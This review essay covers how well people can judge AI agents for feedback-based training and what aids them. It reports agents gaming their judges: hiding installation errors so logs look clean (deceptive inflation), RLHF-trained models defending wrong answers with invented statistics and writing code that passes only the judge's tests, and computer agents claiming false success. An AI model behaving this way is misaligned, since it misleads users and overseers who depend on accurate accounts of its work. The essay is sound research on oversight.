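Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that teaching people how to judge changes only how they turn their goals into choices, in reply to the concern that it could also change what they want the agent to do. For example, someone who judges lottery tickets by partial return prefers a winning ticket to a losing one, but the same person judging by regret may think it a mistake to buy any ticket. Both answers reflect the same wish for money. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of answer, because together they contain more information than either alone.

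In the main training experiment, each trained group's choices fitted the formula it was trained on better than any other group's did, and the choices of people trained on partial return fitted regret worse than the untrained group's did. If the training had merely taught people the game's rewards more thoroughly, one group's choices should have fitted both formulas best. The results are good evidence that the training changed how people judged, though not that it left their own values unchanged, since the experimenters supplied the goal.

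Participants didn't always agree with the rule they were trained to follow. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on regret averaged 6.3, while people trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The second group apparently often chose the clip they thought was worse. That is harmless if the program interprets the answers as partial return, but the data will mislead another team that later reuses it as a record of what people wanted.

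People may also adjust their answers without being trained to follow a rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overrode their own judgements when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. In a Tetris study, however, Knox, Glass and colleagues told 27 students that they were teaching an agent and 30 that they were criticising a recording. They found no measurable difference between the groups in how often students gave feedback or how well the agents learned. Knowing that one is a teacher may matter more in tasks that involve social norms than in Tetris.

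To test directly whether a lesson changes people's values, researchers could ask them to choose between complete routes from the same starting point, before and after the lesson. If chance plays no part in the task, partial return and regret agree on such pairs, so learning either rule gives people no reason to change their answers. If their answers consistently shifted in one direction, the lesson would probably have changed their goal as well.

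## What goes wrong when the environment gets harder?

A clip of Cheetah lasts a second or two and shows everything that matters, and the goal can be stated in one sentence. An agent that installs software may work for a hundred steps, mostly out of sight, towards a goal that its user has only partly described. Each of these differences makes the agent's behavior harder to judge, even for well-briefed people.

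### Longer tasks

Longer tasks take more work to judge, as in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks. The organisers of the BASALT competitions set four tasks in the game: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, pen a pair of farm animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) provides recordings of people doing these tasks and the time paid judges took to compare pairs of attempts, most of them made by programs.

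Suppose a designer wants 1,000 comparisons for each task. The table shows how long a person would take to watch whole attempts one after another, and how many whole attempts the footage would add up to if the comparisons used two-second clips instead.

| Task | Average human attempt | Viewing time, 1,000 pairs of whole attempts | Attempts' worth of play in 1,000 pairs of clips | Time judges took per pair |
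|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 60 s | 33 hours | 67 | 300 s |
| Waterfall | 84 s | 47 hours | 48 | 296 s |
| Animal pen | 119 s | 66 hours | 34 | 320 s |
| House | 391 s | 217 hours | 10 | 375 s |

The clips take 67 minutes to watch, whatever the task. But a cave search divides into 30 clips and a house into about 196, so the clips cover much less of the house-building. Each house-building clip also shows less of what matters, because two seconds of someone placing a block can't show whether the wall will meet the roof.

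Whole attempts show the result, but people may not watch them in full. The judges spent only a quarter longer comparing two houses than comparing two caves, although people's attempts at a house lasted six and a half times as long as their attempts at a cave. Two average human attempts at a house, played side by side, would have taken longer than the judges spent on the whole comparison, which also included answering several questions and writing a justification. The programs' attempts may have been shorter than people's, but some judges probably skipped ahead.

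A preference doesn't show which moment decided it, and this matters more in a long segment. If a run of 100 steps fails because of one wrong click, a preference against that run also counts against the 99 good steps.

To find that click among 100 equally likely steps, the program needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so the program needs at least seven answers. If the judge is right only 80% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.28 bits, and the minimum rises to about 24. A person could instead identify the wrong click in one answer by pointing to it, but they would have to understand the task well enough to recognise it.

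A reward model may correctly predict which clips people prefer and still miss what a long task requires. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that used a simulated teacher with three rules: prefer human play to the agent's, the agent's play to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The team's reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but training on it brought no visible improvement, so the team left it out of the final entry. The team suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but conveyed little about the task. The high accuracy did not reveal this problem, though real judges might have done better than the simulated teacher.

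### When the judge sees less than the agent

In GUIDE's maze games, the agent could see only part of the map. With software agents, the judge often has the partial view. For instance, a user who gives ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that training on such judgements can favour behaviour that merely looks good.

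In the simplest example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The judge sees only a log of messages. Once the driver is installed, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with an added instruction that discards any error messages. Success is worth 11, stopping is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the judge objects to the concealment.

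The log looks the same after a hidden failure as it does when the agent stops, so the judge has to guess. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to a hidden failure. The judge then values the quiet log at

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

A visible failure always gets −4, so hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever p is below 5 / (5 + r). If r is 1, hiding them looks worse only when the judge is more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

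Suppose r is 1, the installation works half the time, and the judge thinks a quiet log is equally likely to mean either thing.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide its errors. The judge knows the goal, knows that agents can hide failures, and dislikes it when they do, but still rewards it on average.

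Being more suspicious doesn't always help. If the installation works only one time in ten, trying is worth −2.5 on average and stopping is worth 1, so the agent should stop. But a judge who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4, so the agent learns to try anyway and leave the errors visible.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent does better in training by making the judge overestimate it. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent accepts a real loss to avoid being underestimated. An agent does this, for example, when it proves that an installation worked by filling the log with details the user doesn't want.

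Their general result says that at least one of these problems must appear whenever partial views lead training to the wrong behaviour. The proof starts from an identity for averages:

judged value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the learned behaviour looks better to the judge than the best behaviour but is actually worse, the judge must overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the judge.

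The judges in their experiments were simulated. When the researchers gave the program an exact description of the judge's beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the program can't learn from the judge's answers how much such hiding matters to the judge. With real people, the program would also have to find out what they believe.

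Some evidence comes from real people with a partial view, but they gave advice instead of judgements. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had people new to machine learning use arrow keys to guide an agent through a Minecraft maze to another character. The participants saw the maze at an angle from above, with part of it obscured, and also from the agent's position. The first experiment had 24 participants. The second had 30 and added water that ended the attempt if the agent entered it.

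Agents earned less reward in the partly hidden maze than in an earlier study where people could see everything, and even less when the maze also had water. These were separate experiments, so the limited view may not explain the whole drop. People also had to give more advice to get the agent around the water. One version of the agent waited two seconds before following each instruction. People had disliked this delay when they could see the whole maze, but in the partly hidden maze this version's ratings improved more than any other's. Perhaps people with an incomplete view appreciated the extra time to think.

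### Goals that a sentence can't settle

A judge who sees a whole attempt may still not know how to weigh its parts. In the BASALT tasks, agents must make a "beautiful" waterfall and build a house in the village's style without harming the village. The organisers chose such goals because reward functions for them are hard to write.

The 2021 rules limited the people giving feedback to 30 minutes of training. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers' proposal, specified contractors who already knew Minecraft, so this was not a test of novices. Teams could request up to ten hours of live feedback when the organisers retrained their agents, but none of the top teams used any. The competition therefore provides more evidence on how people judge finished attempts than on how well they teach.

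*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organisers of the 2022 competition ranked the entries from people's comparisons, using TrueSkill, a rating system for games. The judges were experienced online workers who had to have played Minecraft for at least five hours. They also took a short quiz on things like which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. The pass mark was 65% of the tick boxes, and ticking at random would get about 50% right.

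The judges could watch example videos with explanations of what made them good. For each pair, they answered specific questions, such as which player had chosen the better location, before naming an overall winner and justifying the choice in at least 100 characters. 65 workers made 3,049 comparisons in 273 hours. Milani and colleagues excluded workers who gave inadequate answers, such as the same answers for every task.

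This preparation was enough to recognise large differences. Two human experts received ratings of 2.43 and 2.17, the best program scored 0.73, and a program that acted at random scored −1.35.

The rankings provide only indirect evidence of how much the judges agreed. Shah and colleagues report that the 2021 competition needed thousands of comparisons for a reasonably stable ranking, and that the results were noisy when agents behaved alike. They thought a second round of judging might well reorder the top three teams. An earlier public leaderboard, based on fewer comparisons, was completely different from the final ranking.

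Judges can disagree on such tasks without anyone being wrong, since one may care most about the waterfall and another about the picture. Baraka and colleagues warn that rankings work poorly when a task has several objectives. In BASALT, specific questions revealed differences that a single verdict would have hidden. One team's program created waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players, but chose worse locations and took worse pictures.

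People also have to find a basis for choosing when both attempts fail. One judge preferred a player who had failed to make a waterfall, because "at least they seemed to know how to navigate and move around". That is a sensible tie-breaker, but a reward model trained on many such answers would learn to give higher scores for moving around.

### Content the judge can't check in time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could spot a language model's mistakes before and after it was trained to win human approval. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a coding problem.

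The judges had relevant experience. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and had three minutes for each question. The ten programmers were computer science or electronic engineering students who had used Python before. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

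For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they used a simulated teacher that approved any program passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Real people gave all the verdicts in the table.

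| Task and source of training feedback | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Incorrect answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the readers judged fewer than half of the answers correctly after training.

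The trained models gave the judges fewer of the clues they relied on. An untrained model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained models argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations. Their programs avoided the common errors that people look for first and were harder to read, so the judges depended more on tests they wrote themselves. In one example, a program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. An earlier version had passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test.

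The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their extra errors. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment, made more errors after training, which also rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

Time may have mattered more than expertise for the readers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. The readers had three minutes, which was enough to check a quotation but not the argument. But Wen and colleagues varied neither the time limit nor the judges' expertise, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

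These models were small even for 2024, and the percentages don't carry over to current systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the models being small. If judges reliably miss a kind of error, their feedback doesn't discourage it, and training may make it more common. Models trained on actual correctness instead of approval misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed feedback was the cause.

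### What it takes to judge a computer agent

Agents that operate a computer present most of these difficulties at once. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected recordings of agents working on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers, in runs of up to 100 steps. To measure how well AI models judge such recordings, they first needed reliable human verdicts.

Six computer-science graduate students already familiar with this kind of agent provided the labels. They divided up the platforms and used the software themselves before judging. On a special website, they could replay every screenshot, action and written thought, and had to explain each verdict. Three of them judged each recording independently. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the recording together and decided.

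All three annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 recordings, and the other 282 went to the senior reviewers. Any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.797. That looks high, because without calibration, 83.3% agreement on a yes-or-no question can't give an alpha above about 0.67.

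The researchers discarded 109 recordings because of quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. All the judging and checking took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each recording they kept. At that rate, 100,000 recordings would take nearly 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

Errors of reasoning or planning, such as stopping too early or repeating the same actions, occurred in 86% of the failures. Agents also clicked in the wrong place, misread the screen or forgot what they had already done. Failed runs, which most needed careful checking, were also much longer than successful ones and so took more patience to review.

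The hardest recordings to judge were often false successes, in which the agent claims to have finished a task it hasn't. Some initially fooled the annotators too. The researchers re-examined 373 difficult recordings and found that 18 still had the wrong verdict after the full labelling process.

### An ordinary user with the same recording

Sun and colleagues' figures suggest how hard the job would be for ordinary users, whom they did not test. Their annotators agreed unanimously 75% of the time. If the annotators all made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would have been wrong about 9% of the time. The real error rate could be higher, because people who make the same mistake still agree. An ordinary user, without the annotators' preparation or a second opinion, would probably be wrong more often.

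Their mistakes would probably lean towards approval. In the same study, AI judges accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes, and relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. People may judge differently, but a busy user who reads only the closing message relies on that account even more. Suppose an agent succeeds 43% of the time, as in these recordings, and a user recognises every success but also accepts 30% of the failures. Then 28% of the approvals would go to failed runs, and training on those approvals would reward the agent for claiming success convincingly, even when it had failed.

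An agent can also reach the correct result while taking unwanted actions along the way. The annotators checked whether successful agents had done anything outside the task, such as clicking on an advertisement or briefly archiving an email. They found minor lapses in 59 of 439 successful runs, or 13%. Someone who looked only at the final screen would miss most of these.

The user does have the advantage of knowing what they meant. The researchers wrote about 1,500 instructions and kept about 800 after colleagues screened out those that were ambiguous, impossible to answer or unsuited to the software. A user who asks for a "suitable" hotel can say whether the agent found one, even if the request looks vague to anyone else.

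### What more briefing could fix

If a fully briefed expert who sees the same things and has the same amount of time would make the same mistake, more briefing would not help.

The expert would often do better than an ordinary judge who lacks a rule or a fact. Sun and colleagues count even a correct answer as a failure if the agent guessed it without checking. Most users would approve such an answer unless someone told them about this rule. The BASALT judges needed to know that taking animals from existing pens counts as harming the village. The programmers who judged the trained models could have learned to test large or unusual inputs, which people in the pilot study hadn't used. That might help only for a while, because a model trained on the new judgements could learn to pass those tests too.

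A briefing cannot show the judge of the CUDA installation what happened when the log is quiet. If the briefing warned that agents sometimes hide errors, the judge would also suspect agents that had sensibly stopped. A message stating whether the installation had run and succeeded would solve the problem without a briefing. Similarly, someone with three minutes to check a quarter of an hour's reading needs more time, and a program that has to find one wrong click among 100 steps needs a more specific answer than "bad". When people disagree about a waterfall because their tastes differ, a briefing could settle the matter only by telling them what to like.

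A lesson can teach some specialist knowledge, such as a list of common bugs, but it can't turn a newcomer into a programmer. Even the graduate students, who had used the software and could replay every step, disagreed on a quarter of the recordings. The senior reviewers settled many of these cases by going through the same recordings together, so the recordings often contained the necessary information, but interpreting it took experience and discussion.

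## What can make up for missing knowledge?

A person who can't judge an agent's work alone might be able to do so with the correct answer, a checklist, an adviser, or other people who can outvote them when they're wrong. A designer can also set up the training so that it depends less on the person. Each of these remedies brings in knowledge from another source, and the feedback then depends on that source too.

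### Giving the judge the answer

Suppose a customer with two flight bookings asks an agent to cancel one, and it cancels the wrong one. The conversation reads smoothly, so a reviewer who sees only the conversation may well approve it. Giving the reviewer a note identifying the booking the customer meant would prevent that mistaken approval.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such privileged task information, facts that the judge has and the agent lacks. Small language models acted as agents for simulated airline and shop customers. A larger language model then reviewed the recordings as a critic. For every step it marked as wrong, it explained the mistake and wrote a better action, and the agents trained on both.

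The researchers varied two kinds of help for the critic. The task information included a reference solution, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden circumstances. The detailed instructions described typical errors, such as changing the wrong record or skipping a required check. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that each agent completed.

| What the critic had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Average |
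|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information, detailed instructions | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| Task information, short instructions | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 | 50.3 |
| No task information, detailed instructions | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 | 45.5 |
| No task information, short instructions | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Agent before training | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 38.2 |

Removing the task information lowered scores by an average of 7.5 points when the critic had detailed instructions, and 5.8 when it had short ones. Shortening the instructions lowered scores by only 2.7 points when the critic had the task information, and 1.1 when it didn't. When the critic had detailed instructions, removing the task information lowered the score of the agent that was weakest before training by 12.4 points, and that of the strongest by 2.6.

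In another test, the same model served as both critic and agent, so the critic was no more skilled than the agent it was correcting. The agent's success rate still rose from 65.1% to 69.4%. The task information probably explains much of that gain.

The basic reason applies to people too, since they can't find a fact in a conversation that doesn't contain it, but the size of the effect may differ. A language model can compare every step with a reference solution, which a person might find tedious. Its training also probably covered a good deal about customer service, which may be why the detailed instructions added so little. A person new to customer service could need those instructions more.

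People who know the answer may also judge unfairly. Readers of the heart-operation story rated the same decision lower when they knew it had failed. A judge who knows the customer's hidden circumstances could blame the agent for missing something nobody had told it, or reject a good solution because it differs from the reference. Showing the judge what the agent knew at each step, next to the answer, would help.

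People with an answer sheet may see that a step is wrong without knowing why, and the reason seems to matter. Zeng and colleagues also trained agents on the critic's explanations alone and on its corrected actions alone. The agents trained on explanations did better in all eight comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. To make an answer sheet, someone has to work out the reference solution for every task in advance, which is much easier for a simulated customer than for a real one.

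### Criteria written by an expert

An expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that any good business plan must meet, and leave the checking to others. This helps because a business plan has no single right answer to show a judge.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a small language model with expert rubrics. They work for Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and so has an interest in the result. Experts wrote 1,000 requests, mostly for business documents, schedules and other practical work, and a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria for each. A language model checked each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the share that the answer met, so meeting 28 of 30 criteria earned 0.93.

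After training on about 900 of the requests, the model satisfied 73.4% of the criteria on new requests, up from 57.9%. It also improved from 41.1% to 51.2% on a separate test of long conversations. These results come from a single training run, with no comparison to cheaper rubrics or ordinary human feedback. The closest thing to such a comparison is an earlier study cited by Mehta and colleagues, which found an accuracy gap of about 27 points between rubrics written by people and those written by models.

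A good criterion can supply knowledge that the checker lacks. For factual questions, the experts put the answer into the criterion, so the checker only had to look for it. They also worked out what the user really wanted. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish economics article. A checker who took the request literally might reward a beginner's vocabulary list, but a criterion about advanced vocabulary would prevent that.

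All this takes a lot of expert time. One expert drafted each request and a reference answer, and the criteria were written next. A second expert reviewed the result, and a senior reviewer settled disputes. At 21 criteria per request, the average in the project's public test set, the training set would contain around 21,000 criteria. Each criterion was also tested on the checker. This meant grading an answer by hand, confirming that the checker gave the same verdict, then editing the answer so that the verdict should flip and confirming that it did. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the checker marked "his heart" as a violation, so the criterion's author had to define alliteration more precisely. The same test would work for human checkers, who can misread a criterion just as easily.

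A cheaper approach is to ask experts for a few explained judgements and turn their reasons into a general rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this with about 100 examples. Their model rewrites a user's question as a search query. The experts graded rewritten queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria:

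Rubric score = 0.35 × meaning + 0.25 × key names + 0.25 × specificity + 0.15 × clean wording

Each criterion is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A query that gets 0.5 for specificity and 1 on every other criterion scores 0.875 overall. During training, a language model applied the rubric, alongside an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

With the rubric, the answer appeared in the top three search results for up to 74.0% of new questions. With the automatic measure alone, it appeared there for 71.9%, no better than searching for the user's original question. The rubric itself therefore added about two points. A plain hit-or-miss reward made the queries worse, at 68.0%. Bansal and colleagues had specialist fields such as finance in mind but tested the method on general-knowledge questions, so the result is little evidence of how well 100 examples can replace real expertise.

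They also warn that if the experts forget a criterion, the reward leaves it out and every later judgement ignores it, however many people or programs do the checking.

### One adviser or two opponents

Experts can't write a rubric for everything a user might ask, but an AI model can explain a particular answer when asked. The judge then has to decide whether to believe the explanation. One proposed safeguard is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

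*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people who answered questions about a science-fiction story without reading it. Each question had two possible answers. Two language models that had read the story debated for three rounds, each arguing for a different answer. They could quote the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

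Judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. Readers with the full text had scored about 89% in earlier work, so the debate supplied nearly all the information the judges lacked. The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They gave about two thirds of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy.

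Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, so these judges weren't ordinary newcomers. The quotations also mattered, because without them a debater could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way to notice. The judges lacked only the text. Anyone who reads well can follow an argument about a story once they see the right passages, but that may not be true of an argument about a mathematical proof.

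*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment without the text. The researchers asked non-expert judges about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who again could argue for either answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

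Debate evidently changed some mistaken minds, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages would fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups of that size, debate's advantage over a single adviser (57.6% against 48.8%) could easily be due to chance. People with differing prior beliefs did better on claims about COVID-19, reaching 70.1% with debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Language models that played people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

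The usual comparison also favours debate, because the lone adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas a normal assistant tries to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several kinds of structured help with letting people consult a strong model freely, and found no overall advantage for structured help in either of its two studies. People will do well by believing a model that is nearly always right, but their feedback will then mostly repeat the model's opinion and fail in the cases where a human check was needed.

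Debate should be most useful when nobody knows whether the adviser is right. When Khan and colleagues selected the arguments that a judge would find most persuasive, language-model judges reached more accurate verdicts in debates but less accurate ones with a lone adviser, because persuasion helped the adviser most when it was wrong. A truthful opponent limits the harm from misleading persuasion but doesn't remove it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), changing how one side argued shifted 369 people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

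These experiments all measured people's verdicts, but none trained an agent on them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to decide training rewards, but its judges are language models.

### When the advice is wrong

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people notice bad advice by planting errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own, scoring each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, which gave 26 usable errors. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any scores had been altered.

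The raters rejected 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the accurate ones. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they seldom adopted the errors they missed. They changed about 66 of their 312 ratings on the tampered items, and only about 11 of those moved towards the planted score.

That is reassuring about deference, but these people were well protected against it because they knew the work, had been warned, and had already given a score. A novice who sees the AI's verdict first has no opinion of their own to compare it with. Asking for the person's judgement before showing the AI's is a simple precaution, but it can make people stubborn. Dong and colleagues' raters changed only 17% of their ratings when the AI's score was accurate, so they ignored most of the good advice too.

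The good advice seemed to help a little. Where the researchers hadn't tampered with the scores, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. Measured against references based only on people's unaided ratings, the error fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of that improvement may have come from rating them a second time.

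In one video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI adviser flagged the mistake, which a rater could confirm in any biology textbook, much as Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on the marked quotations. Raters don't have to trust an adviser as much when it points to something they can check as when it gives only a score.

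### Using feedback only to guide the search

Most methods turn people's answers into a reward, so a person's false belief becomes part of the agent's goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) uses the answers only to decide where the agent should explore next.

The method needs a picture of the goal, such as a kitchen with everything in its intended place. People see two situations that the robot has already reached and say which is closer to that goal. A program uses these answers to estimate how far each situation is from the goal, with the same kind of formula that fits a reward model to preferences. The robot returns to a promising situation, called a breadcrumb, and tries random actions from there.

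The policy learns separately, from recordings of what happened. Any series of actions that took the robot from one situation to another is a valid example of how to get there, however people judged it. The robot collects such examples for every situation it reaches, eventually including the goal. A wrong answer sends the robot to explore in a bad place but can't teach it that the bad place is the goal.

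Mountain Car, which Torne and colleagues didn't test, shows the difference. A novice would say that a car on the right-hand slope is closer to the flag than one high on the left, although the car on the left may be about to gather the speed it needs. Suppose the program learns estimated distances of 1 for the right slope and 3 for the left. It picks a starting point with

chance of picking a situation ∝ exp(−α × estimated distance)

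where α sets how far the program trusts people's answers. With α at 1, it still picks the left slope 12% of the time. Sooner or later a run from there reaches the flag, and the policy learns the route. With α at 3, it picks the left slope about once in 400 attempts, so the same false belief causes a much longer delay.

The researchers tested the method with 109 non-experts in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 answers about a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. They asked each person for about 30 answers, which took less than two minutes. The robot learned the task, and did better than with simulated answers or with 1,670 answers from four people. The crowd gave 60% more answers than the four people, however, so its variety may not be why it did better than they did. Real robots learned to move an object with about 130 answers over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 answers over six hours, after starting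 from five demonstrations.

When the researchers added random errors to simulated answers, the robot took longer but still succeeded. They didn't test a mistake that everyone shares. In principle the robot would still succeed, because it never stops exploring, but in a large environment it may never do so in practice. In the paper's simulations, agents that explored without human guidance did far worse.

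Someone also has to specify the goal correctly from the start. A person can do this for a tidy kitchen but not for a beautiful waterfall. Even for the kitchen, a picture of the finished room doesn't show how gently the robot should handle the plates.

Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, also use advice only to steer exploration, and they give it less weight when the adviser is less certain. Their agent crosses a frozen lake of 144 squares, a fifth of them holes, and earns a reward only for reaching the far corner. Before the agent starts, an adviser marks some squares as good or bad, and the program adjusts the agent's initial habits to match. The agent then learns from the real reward.

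One of the researchers, who knew the whole map, advised on a tenth of the squares. The agent collected an average total reward of 9,768 when the program treated this advice as certain, 6,121 at an uncertainty of 0.4 and 1,126 at 0.8. It collected 698 without advice, which was not significantly different from the result at 0.8. The researchers set the uncertainty themselves and the advice was always well informed, so the experiment simulates hesitant advisers but doesn't test the effect of mistaken advice.

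Their formula shows how a confident mistake could do more harm than a hesitant one. An agent with four possible moves starts with a 25% chance of each. If the adviser marks a neighbouring square as a hole, the chance of stepping there falls to 22% at an uncertainty of 0.8, to 14% at 0.4 and to zero when the adviser is certain. If the warning is false, a hesitant adviser slows the agent somewhat, while a certain one can rule out a good route before the agent has tried it. A novice who gives this kind of advice should therefore be able to say "I'm not sure".

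### Pooling several novices

As in the delivery example, a majority vote corrects scattered errors but not shared ones, and a real crowd may make both kinds. Suppose there are two crowds in which every judge misjudges 20% of the clips. In the first, all the errors are independent. In the second, a shared misconception misleads everyone on the same 10% of clips, and the remaining errors are independent. The table shows how often the majority is wrong in each crowd.

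| | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 20% | 5.8% | Almost 0% |
| Half of the errors shared | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

The second crowd gains almost nothing from adding judges beyond the first few. A program that learns to imitate a teacher, as in GUIDE, has the same limitation because it supplies more answers but no new knowledge. Giving everyone the same AI adviser could turn independent errors into shared ones. In *EduPanel*, agreement among the raters rose from 0.38 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, after they saw the AI's scores. Seeing the same scores would make raters agree more even if those scores were wrong, so the rise is weak evidence for Dong and colleagues' view that the AI helped.

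A simple majority also gives a careless judge as much say as a careful one. A program can do better by estimating each person's reliability, and with independent errors it doesn't need to know any right answers. Suppose three judges are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time on choices between two clips. The first two will then agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. For any two judges,

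2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × accuracy of one − 1) × (2 × accuracy of the other − 1)

Three agreement rates give three equations, which the program can solve for all three judges' accuracies if it assumes that the judges do better than chance. It can then weight each vote by log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. If the best judge chooses A and the other two choose B, A wins by 2.20 to 1.80 and has a 60% chance of being right.

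This calculation can rank novices above an expert when the novices share errors. For example, an expert might always be right, while two novices with the same misconception are each right 60% of the time and agree with each other on 95% of pairs. The same equations would then put the novices' accuracy at 97% and the expert's at 61%. Screening people by how well they agree with others carries a similar risk. Khan and colleagues chose their 21 judges partly by agreement, but they also read the judges' explanations, which can reveal a misconception that isn't apparent from the votes.

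Discussion may be better at bringing out what one well-informed person knows when the group is diverse. Carro and colleagues tried both voting and discussion in panels of three to seven judges, made up of either people or language models. For people, weighted voting after a debate gave the highest accuracy, up from 45.8% to 65.3%. When similar judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even if the correct judges had started out more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often. Diversity helps if it brings in people who don't share the group's misconception, so a designer might recruit judges with different experience of the task instead of more of the same kind.

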